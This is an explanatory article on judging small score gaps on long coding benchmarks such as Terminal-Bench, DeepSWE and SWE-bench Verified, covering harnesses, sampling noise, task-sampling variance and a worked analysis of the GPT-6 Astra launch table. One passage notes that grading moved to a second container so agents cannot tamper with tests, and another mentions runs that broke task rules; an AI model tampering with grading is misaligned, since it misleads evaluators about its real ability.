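# Small Score Gaps on Long Coding Benchmarks: How to Judge Whether a New AI Model Is a Large Step

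## What long coding benchmarks measure and how a launch reports them

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic check of whether each attempt succeeded. AI companies use benchmarks to compare a new model with their older models and with competitors' models. In the simplest kind, a model writes one short function for each task. In a long coding benchmark, the model works on a computer for minutes or hours, reading files, running commands, editing code and testing the result.

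Long coding benchmarks give each model a single percentage score. The best models often score within one to three percentage points of each other, yet their makers still describe new releases as large advances. Whether a two-point lead supports that description depends on what the percentage measures and how the company obtained it.

### One task from start to finish

Each task in Datacurve's *DeepSWE* benchmark is a folder of files. One file holds the instruction the agent reads. Others hold the setup steps for a software environment, tests the agent does not see, a reference solution, and technical details such as the code repository and the limits on the attempt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly describes each task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, as an instruction, an environment and a test script.

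In a hypothetical task of this type, the model must add a feature to an open-source library that downloads files. The library should retry failed downloads, up to a limit the user sets.

The evaluator's software first builds a container, usually with Docker. The container is an isolated environment with its own system files, the library's code as it stood at a certain moment, and the programs needed to compile that code. Every model starts from an identical copy.

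A language model only reads and writes text, so another program, called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), connects it to the container. The harness gives the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the library's files. The harness runs the command inside the container and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model might then open the file that handles downloads, change it, compile the code, and fix the resulting error. Each exchange is a step, and a long task can take many steps. The Terminal-Bench team plotted attempts at version 3.0 of its benchmark on axes that run to 1,250 steps and 800,000 output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The harness also determines when to stop and what to remove from the context when the exchange exceeds the amount of text the model can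 take in at once.

An agent is a language model together with its harness. Harnesses include Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, Terminus 2 from the Terminal-Bench team, and the small, model-neutral mini-SWE-agent. A score on a long benchmark measures the model and harness together, so Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of the two. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2.

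The attempt ends when the agent signals that it has finished or when time runs out. The evaluator then grades only the files the agent has left behind. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench software copies those files into a second container and runs the tests there, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the grading.

The tests then check how the changed library behaves, such as whether a download that fails twice succeeds on the third try and whether the library gives up at the limit. Datacurve's testers check only observable behaviour, so the agent can write the code in its own way. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark from the company Scale AI, a solution must pass new tests that failed on the original code and still pass the tests that passed before. Scoring is pass or fail, so an agent that builds the retry feature perfectly but breaks one old function scores zero,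 the same as an agent that writes nothing.

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task (a run through the whole benchmark is one attempt at each of its tasks). Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, evaluators usually make several. With $N$ tasks and $K$ attempts at each, of which the agent passes $k_i$ on task $i$, the pass rate is

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{K}.$$

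Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and the official command for running it specifies five attempts at each, or 330 in total. A single attempt therefore changes the pass rate by 0.3 percentage points, and solving a task on all five attempts instead of none adds 1.5 points. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 52% is two points, although it is a relative increase of 4%.

### The main benchmarks and the length of their tasks

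SWE-bench Verified is the oldest of the five benchmarks that come up most in this context. OpenAI published it in 2024 with the original SWE-bench team. It consists of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects on GitHub, and the agent has to change the code to resolve each one. These tasks are short compared with those in the other four benchmarks.

Scale Labs built SWE-bench Pro because the best models were already solving more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model in the first comparison, solved 23.3% of the new benchmark's public tasks. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Scale Labs has published 731 of them, 276 come from startups' private code, and the remaining 858 are held back. On average, a reference solution changes 107 lines of code across four files.

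Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work, much of it programming. The Laude Institute and Harbor, a framework for running agents on such tasks, host it. The version 2.0 paper, *Terminal-Bench* (2026), presents 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of them. Version 2.1, which followed, kept all 89 tasks. Version 3.0, released in July 2026, replaced them with 74 new tasks in seven domains. Some tasks now require a CAD file, a formal proof or a music score instead of a program. For version 4.0, a month later, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and limited every attempt to eight hours. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute support the leaderboard runs, and several of these funders also appear on the leaderboard.

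Tasks described as long vary widely in length, even within Terminal-Bench. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 4 minutes 34 seconds per task on version 2.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 8 minutes 20 seconds. Astra used about 292,000 tokens per task. On version 4.0, Astra used 1.5 billion tokens in total, according to *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a copy of the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors. Over 330 attempts, that is roughly 4.5 million tokens each, about fifteen times as many as on version 2.1. This comparison is only rough because the harnesses differed and the two organisations may not count tokens the same way.

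DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 tasks from 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, people wrote the tasks from scratch and never merged the solutions into the projects, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in its training data. For the public leaderboard, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent without internet access and attempts each task four times. An attempt that runs out of time or context counts as a failure, but one that fails because of the model provider or the infrastructure is excluded from the score. According to the benchmark's page on Harbor, all leaderboard attempts ran on machines of the cloud company Modal.

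FrontierSWE is at the long end of the range. The current version, from September 2026, has 34 tasks with a budget of 20 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. One task is to reimplement the version-control program git in the programming language Zig, and another is to train a weather-forecasting model. Pass or fail would be too crude a measure for projects of that size, so each attempt gets a score between 0 and 100%. The benchmark's makers run every model five times per task in their own harness and average the results.

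### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", Fried (2026) reported in the Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that Astra is the best model for software engineering to date and includes a table with six coding results.

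Readers can calculate two differences from such a table. The predecessor gain is a new model's score minus that of the same developer's previous model, here GPT-5.6 Sol. The rival margin is the new model's score minus that of the best competing model. OpenAI publishes only the scores, so the last two columns below show differences calculated from them.

| Coding result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival listed | Predecessor gain | Rival margin |
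|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% | +20.6 | +2.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 72.7% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8% | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 60.6% | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% | +3.9 | −0.4 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 47.5% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% | +5.8 | −0.2 |
| Database migration (OpenAI's internal test) | 63.9% | 42.7% | Claude Fable 5.1, 57.8% | +21.2 | +6.1 |
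| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 65.1 | Claude Opus 5, 68.1 | +1.9 | −1.1 |

The FrontierCode and Artificial Analysis rows are scores or index values, not plain pass rates, so a point there is not quite equivalent to a point on Terminal-Bench.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 both consist of long software tasks, but the release looks very different depending on which row you read. Astra's gain over its predecessor equals between 13 and 14 of the 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench, but only about one and a half of the 113 on DeepSWE. Its 2.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench over Anthropic's best generally available model of that week also equals less than one and a half tasks. A rival is ahead in three of the six rows.

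None of this refutes Brockman, who was talking about the whole model. The same announcement includes larger changes outside ordinary coding. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks in the same style, Astra scored 64.6%, compared with 22.4% for Sol and 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. But the coding table alone gives his phrase mixed support, because only two rows support it strongly and one of those is a test that OpenAI built.

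### What OpenAI discloses about the scores

Under the table, OpenAI notes that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before and between its actions. If OpenAI tested several levels and reported the best result, that score will tend to be slightly higher than a repeat run at the same level would give, because the highest of several noisy measurements is partly due to luck. The size of this effect is hard to tell from the maximum alone. OpenAI adds that it ran the GPT models in its research environment or through its API, where the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

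OpenAI gives more detail about how it tested the models for some rows. For FrontierCode, it prints the extra instruction it gave Astra, which asks for clean code and no needless test files. For ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, it says it lifted the time limit for its own two models. For a health benchmark, it says it tested the Claude models itself.

The Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE rows have no such note. OpenAI does not report the harness, the number of attempts, the machines or the effort level behind each maximum, or who ran the competing models. It also gives no margin of error and no results for single tasks. Without single-task results, readers cannot make a paired comparison, which compares two models task by task on the same tasks instead of by their totals. A paired comparison depends on the discordant tasks, those that one model solves and the other does not, and readers cannot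 identify them from two percentages.

The harness matters more than usual here because on launch day OpenAI also introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes during a long session and search earlier parts of it. If Astra had that feature on Terminal-Bench and Sol did not, some of the 20.6-point gap comes from Codex rather than the model.

The scores in OpenAI's row suggest that each model made five complete runs through Terminal-Bench 4.0. The benchmark has 66 tasks, and no number of passes in one to four complete runs rounds to Astra's 57.9%, but 191 passes in the 330 attempts of five runs does. The scores for Sol (123 passes) and Claude Fable 5.1 (184) also fit five runs. OpenAI's row therefore probably follows the benchmark's standard procedure, and Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is probably seven passes in 330 attempts.

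It is less clear where OpenAI got its rivals' scores. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reproduces the table from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.1 two days earlier. That table gives the same 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 as OpenAI's, from a test with Anthropic's safeguards switched on, which caused the model to fail some tasks. For the older Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported 42.0%, while OpenAI reported 44.5%, the value on the public leaderboard. For Claude Opus 5, OpenAI reported 52.6% and Anthropic 52.3%, while Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard lists 53.9%. The likeliest explanation is that OpenAI assembled the row from more than one source, though the leaderboard may also have changed in the meantime.

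The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported the day after the launch that nobody had independently reproduced any of the figures. The article wrongly says that OpenAI compared Astra only with its own previous system; the table also has columns for four models from Anthropic and Google. The public Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard now has entries for both leading models of early September. In Snorkel AI's copy, Astra scores 58.2% in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 57.9% in Claude Code, with later releases above them. Astra's score is very close to OpenAI's figure and that of its predecessor, Sol, is identical, so Astra's gain over Sol holds up, at 20.9 points. Its lead over Fable has shrunk from 2.1 points to 0.3, which is equivalent to one attempt out of 330, with five attempts per task.

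Snorkel AI gives a margin of ±2.8 points for Astra and ±3.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, which it attributes to run-to-run noise, the variation in score when the same agent repeats the same tasks. It does not specify whether the margin is a standard error or a 95% interval. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimated score or difference. A 95% interval is a range built so that, over many repetitions, it contains the true value about 95% of the time, and it usually extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. Under either reading, a gap of 0.3 points is well within the noise and a gap of 20.9 points is well outside it, but a gap of 2.1 points needs a proper calculation.

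Repeating the same 66 tasks does not show whether a result would hold on other tasks. The Terminal-Bench team could reasonably have chosen a different 66, and the resulting variation in score is called task-sampling noise. Astra beat Sol by only 1.4 points on DeepSWE, another reasonable set of long coding tasks, so its gain on Terminal-Bench may not hold elsewhere. DeepSWE may be closer to saturation, the point at which leading models solve so much of a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Or Astra may have improved mainly at the kind of work in Terminal-Bench.

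The difference in scores may not come only from the models. Astra ran in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, with different context management, and Anthropic's safeguards stopped Claude Fable 5.1 on some tasks that it might otherwise have solved. Comparing the whole products may be enough for someone choosing between them, but Brockman's claim was about the model.

Astra completed thirteen or fourteen more of the 66 tasks than Sol, but an engineer can't tell from that count how many hours of work Astra would save, or whether its step over Sol was bigger than the steps that came before it.

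## Why the same agent scores differently from run to run

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Anthropic's own test and 57.9% on the public leaderboard. The settings may have differed, but even a rerun with the same settings would probably have given a different score. A language model rarely writes the same long text twice, and in a coding task a small change in the text can decide whether the final code works.

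### From one token to a failed task

A model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

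If only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the model picks the first one 52% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 62% of the time at 0.2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of sampling.

A different token might only change the wording of a chatbot's answer, but it can change more in an agent because the harness acts on what the model writes. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one different token can change the next command, and therefore its output and everything the model reads afterward.

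*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes how two runs of the same task diverged. The open model Qwen3-32B had to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django so that an ordinary Python loop could go through the pages into which the class divides a long list. The two attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the model searched a single file whose path it had assumed, while in the second it searched the whole directory. The assumed path was correct, but the model inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. In the second attempt, it examined more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

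### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Both Django attempts ran at temperature 0, where the same input should in theory always give the same output. In practice, the scores themselves vary slightly. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

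A model adds up many numbers to compute the score for each possible next token. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chips divide up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on which other requests arrive at the same moment. This varying load is the primary reason nearly all model services give inconsistent output, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

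These rounding differences affect only the last digits of a token's score, so they change the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. But long attempts have many chances for this to happen. If rounding changed one token in 10,000 on average, an attempt of 10,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

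Sending requests one at a time does not remove all the variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested requests alone and in a fixed order, and answers could still change when the server reused stored calculations for the opening part of a prompt. Servers often reuse calculations this way for agents, which resend the growing conversation to the model at every step.

The environment also adds variation. A command may finish just before its time limit in one attempt and just after it in the next. Hydari and Iqbal also list clock time, live data and failed connections among the factors that fixing the random draw cannot control.

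### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's benchmark score varies from run to run. They tested three open models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, for 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, producing 60,000 attempts and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 calls per attempt.

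The three models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview, and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, and is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark. The researchers built one of the harnesses, nano-agent, themselves, so none of the models could have trained with it. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in the other harness, R2E-Gym.

The best and worst of the ten complete runs in each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its recommended temperature, but single runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who happened to get the lowest score first and the highest second could report a five-point improvement without changing anything.

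The table below gives the standard deviation for each configuration, which is the typical distance between a single run and the average, in points.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
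| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six rows, although it should make scores more stable. The standard deviation was higher in four rows, but ten runs are too few to show that those increases are real. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who chose it for repeatability would be testing a much weaker agent.

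Temperature 0 did make attempts diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, and for Qwen3-32B it moved from 9 to 32. At either setting, attempts usually diverged within the first few percent of their length.

Early divergence does not always change the result, because two different solutions can both pass. The noise in the total depends on how many tasks have an uncertain outcome. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of passing task $i$, and attempts are independent, the standard deviation of one complete run through $N$ tasks is

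$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

A task that the agent always passes or always fails adds nothing to the run-to-run variation in its score, and a task with a 50% chance of passing adds the most. Over five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym would pass 15.5% of tasks every time and 52.9% at least once, so it would have both passes and failures on 37.4% of tasks. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had mixed results on 27.1% of tasks, and its scores also varied less between runs.

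Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier because an early difference has more steps in which to grow. That is plausible, but under the formula, noise rises only if there are more tasks that the agent passes on some runs and fails on others. An agent with hours to work can also run its own tests and recover from a bad start. Their experiment cannot settle the question because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short and the three models are mid-sized open ones, not frontier models. Neither harness shortened or summarised the exchange as it grew, as commercial harnesses do, and this might add more variation.

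### How many runs a small gap requires

Suppose two identical agents each complete one run, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the experiment. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of $1.5 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1 points, so they will finish two or more points apart about a third of the time.

More runs reduce this noise. If each agent completes $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how large $n$ must be to detect a true gap of $\Delta$ points:

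$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With the 1.96, two equally good agents appear different only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real gap of that size four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a two-point gap requires 9 runs per agent, and a one-point gap requires 36.

An evaluator needs four times as many runs to detect a gap half as large just as clearly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, $n$. The next table gives the number of complete runs needed per agent for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in the experiment.

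| True gap | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Running one agent through all of SWE-bench Verified 36 times takes 18,000 attempts. A single run is enough to establish a ten-point gain, but single runs give little support for a claimed gain of one or two points.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, tested what happens when evaluators use too few runs by repeating one task many times instead of using many tasks. The agent had to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and the researchers scored the program on a million flights that the agent never saw. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect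 ranking scores 1.

In the main experiment, which accounts for 312 of their 584 runs, the researchers paired each of three harnesses with each of two open models and ran each pairing 52 times. When they excluded runs that broke the task's rules, the average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while repeated runs of a single pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When they compared two harnesses on the same model using only three runs of each, the weaker harness came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible selections of runs. Telling two harnesses apart on one model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

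A further 156 runs used GLM-5.3, a larger version of one of the models, GLM-5.3 Flash. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, more than seven standard errors from zero, so the improvement was real. Even so, the smaller model won 28% of comparisons between single runs, which is how often a developer who tried each model once would have chosen the wrong one. These percentages apply to one task. A benchmark's total is steadier because it averages over many tasks.

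### What repeated runs of recent models show

There is less evidence on frontier models. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by having them build 32 web applications and add nine features to each, one after another. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI ran through the whole benchmark three times. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Fable 5 averaged 69.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62.2 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The standard deviations were much larger for Claude Opus 4.8 (2.3), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2.8) and the small GPT-5.6 Luna (4.3).

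Three runs are too few to show that the best models have little run-to-run noise. Claude Fable 5's result is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere between about 0.3 and 3 points. EvoWeb's score also penalises early failures more than late ones, so its noise differs from that of a plain pass rate. Nukrai and colleagues decline to rank Claude Fable 5 above Kimi K3, which scored 1.0 point lower in a single run.

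The variation between runs also depends on the kind of work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on six scientific benchmarks. Gains from ordinary engineering varied modestly between runs, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more.

The SWE-bench results allow a rough estimate of the noise in Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks have the same mix of stable and unstable tasks as SWE-bench's 500, one complete run would have a standard deviation of $1.5 \times \sqrt{500/66}$, or 4.1 points. For comparison, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.0 to 5.9 points for nine agents that each made three runs through 65 tasks.

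Averaging five runs reduces the standard error of an agent's score from 4.1 points to 1.8, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.6 points. Astra's 2.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table is smaller than that. So is the 2.1-point difference between Claude Fable 5.1's own two scores, which chance alone could explain. Astra's 20.6-point gain over Sol is about eight standard errors, far too large to be run-to-run noise. Five runs per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about seven points. Detecting a two-point gap with the same probability would take each agent about 67 complete runs, or 20 billion tokens at Astra's rate of use.

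The margins of ±2.8 and ±3.8 points in Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard are probably 95% intervals, since the estimated standard error of 1.8 points corresponds to a 95% interval of ±3.6. They are too large to be standard errors. Even in the noisiest possible case, where every task had the same 58% chance of success, Astra's standard error would be only 2.7 points.

On DeepSWE v1.1, with 113 tasks and four attempts at each, the same method gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a difference, larger than Astra's 1.4-point gain over Sol. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) used the published DeepSWE attempts of 18 recent models to examine how much a single attempt reveals. He repeatedly drew one attempt per task for each combination of model and effort level, and measured how closely the results on each task correlated with the full benchmark scores. Even with partial credit for unfinished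 solutions, only 22 of the 113 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of draws, and only 11 did with pass-or-fail scoring.

All these estimates treat the tasks as fixed, so uncertainty about the choice of tasks comes on top.

### The lucky leader

A leaderboard adds another problem, because readers look at whichever agent came first. Suppose ten equally good agents each complete one run, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The leader will probably be an agent that had good luck. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader's expected score is $1.54 \times 1.5$, or 2.3 points, above its true level. The excess would be 0.8 points with two agents and 2.8 with twenty. If the evaluator runs the leader again, its expected score drops back to the true level, because the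 luck does not carry over.

Suppose the ten agents appear one after another. The second has a one-in-two chance of setting a new record, the third one in three, and so on. On average, about two of the nine later agents will set a record, and their developers could each announce a "new state of the art" even though no agent was better than the first.

Luck in the existing record also makes real progress harder to detect. If an eleventh agent is truly one point better than the other ten, it has only a 23% chance of taking the lead with a single run. Narrowly setting or missing a record is therefore weak evidence about whether a new agent is better.

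The same selection can happen inside a company before it publishes results. OpenAI's table reports the maximum score at any effort level. If two levels were equally good and OpenAI ran each five times on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the higher of the two averages would exceed the true score by about one point on average, half of Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1. The bias shrinks if one level is clearly better, because luck then affects the choice less. Astra later scored 58.2% on the leaderboard, slightly above OpenAI's 57.9%, so there is no sign that luck inflated the launch figure. A company can avoid the bias by choosing the effort level first, then rerunning the benchmark at that level and reporting only the new runs.

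## How much a score depends on which tasks are in the test

If OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through Terminal-Bench 4.0 a thousand times, it would know the model's pass rate on the benchmark's 66 tasks almost exactly, but it still wouldn't know how well Astra would do on 66 other terminal tasks of the same kind. More runs reduce run-to-run noise but not task-sampling noise, because every run uses the same tasks.

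### Where the variance comes from

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set, which he calls a super-population. The evaluator wants to know the model's average score on that larger set, which the benchmark score estimates.

Suppose an evaluator draws $N$ tasks and lets an agent attempt each one $K$ times. Its average over the $K$ attempts at task $i$ is its chance of passing, $p_i$, plus some luck with a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. The chance $p_i$ also differs from task to task, with a variance of $\text{Var}(p)$. Luck within a task is unrelated to which task the evaluator drew, so the two variances add up, and averaging over $N$ tasks divides the total by $N$:

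$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{K}\right].$$

$\text{Var}(p)$ is large when some tasks are easy for the agent and others are impossible. The score then depends heavily on how many of each the test happens to contain. The mean of $p(1-p)$ is large when the agent often passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. More attempts reduce only this second term's contribution. If the tasks stay fixed, $\text{Var}(p)$ drops out of the formula, leaving only run-to-run noise.

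An agent that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest would average 50% on a 66-task test, and so would an agent with a 50% chance on every task. With one attempt per task, both scores would have a standard error of 6.2 points. With five attempts per task, the standard error would fall to 2.8 points for the second agent but stay at 6.2 for the first, even though the first agent gets the same score every time it repeats the test.

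For pass-or-fail tasks, the two parts of the variance always add up to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the average pass rate, so anyone can calculate the standard error of a single run from the score and the number of tasks. For several runs, the evaluator also needs to know how the variance divides between the two parts, which requires results for each task.

### The 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0

Each task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is worth 1.5 points. At Astra's launch score of 57.9%, $s(1-s)$ is 0.244. If we assume for illustration that the mean of $p(1-p)$ is 0.08, then $\text{Var}(p)$ is 0.164, and the standard errors, in points, are as follows.

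| Attempts per task | On the same 66 tasks | On other tasks of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.0 |

The value of 0.08 is assumed but plausible. If the margins on Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard are 95% intervals over five runs, they imply about 0.07 for Astra and 0.12 for Claude Fable 5.1. As the value rises from 0.07 to 0.12, the five-attempt standard error for other tasks falls only from 5.3 to 4.7 points.

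The next table applies the assumption to the two gaps from the launch, with five attempts per task. The calculation treats the two models' scores as independent, so it adds their squared standard errors.

| Gap | 95% interval, same tasks | 95% interval, other tasks of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, 2.1 points | −2.2 to 6.4 | −12.4 to 16.6 |
| Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.6 points | 16.3 to 24.9 | 6.3 to 34.9 |

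On the same tasks, the intervals agree with the rougher estimate from SWE-bench that only the gain over Sol can be distinguished from noise. That gain also holds for other tasks of this kind, but the interval is wide enough that the improvement could be modest or enormous.

A gap between these sizes can be clear on the benchmark's own tasks but uncertain on other tasks of the same kind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, gave Astra 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Claude Fable 5.1 52%. With three attempts per task, the number given in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this seven-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors on the same 66 tasks. It is only 0.9 standard errors when generalizing to other tasks of the same kind. Artificial Analysis tested the models independently, but it used the same tasks as everyone else, so its result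 does not reduce task-sampling noise.

The independence assumption makes the intervals for other tasks too wide. Both models attempted the same 66 tasks, and unusually hard tasks would probably lower both scores. A paired comparison accounts for this, but it requires the results for each task, which OpenAI left out.

Even these generous intervals do not explain why Astra gained 20.6 points over Sol on Terminal-Bench but only 1.4 on DeepSWE. With the same assumed value of 0.08 for both benchmarks, the two gains are 2.2 standard errors apart. Choosing tasks at random from one common pool is unlikely to produce a difference that large. Saturation on DeepSWE or a difference in the kind of work is a more likely explanation.

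### More attempts or more tasks

The official Terminal-Bench procedure makes five attempts at each of 66 tasks, or 330 in total. With one attempt at each of 330 different tasks, the standard error of the score as an estimate of performance on similar tasks would be 2.7 points instead of 5.2. Each additional attempt at the same task reduces the error by less than the one before. In an example by Miller, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, making two attempts per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. With the values assumed here for Terminal-Bench, five attempts cut the variance by about a quarter, and unlimited attempts would cut it by a third.

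Analysts who make the common mistake of pooling all 330 attempts as if they were independent tasks also get 2.7 points for the real benchmark. That figure is too small for how much the score would vary with other tasks of the same kind, and too large for how much it would vary if the same 66 tasks were run again. Miller warns against pooling because several attempts at one question are not independent draws.

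He also warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. Repeated runs then give the same score, but the variance in these chances across questions, $\text{Var}(p)$, triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the score depends more on which questions are in the test.

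Detecting a small gap requires far more tasks than any long coding benchmark has. An evaluator who makes five attempts per task and treats the scores as independent would need about 7,000 tasks like those in Terminal-Bench to detect a true two-point gap 80% of the time. With 66 tasks, the smallest gap they could detect that often is about 20 points. Miller's own example is more favourable because he pairs the questions and assumes that the two models' results are moderately correlated and free of run-to-run noise. Even so, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. Most benchmark makers could not produce a thousand tasks that each run for hours and need a hand-built environment.

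### Both kinds of noise in one experiment

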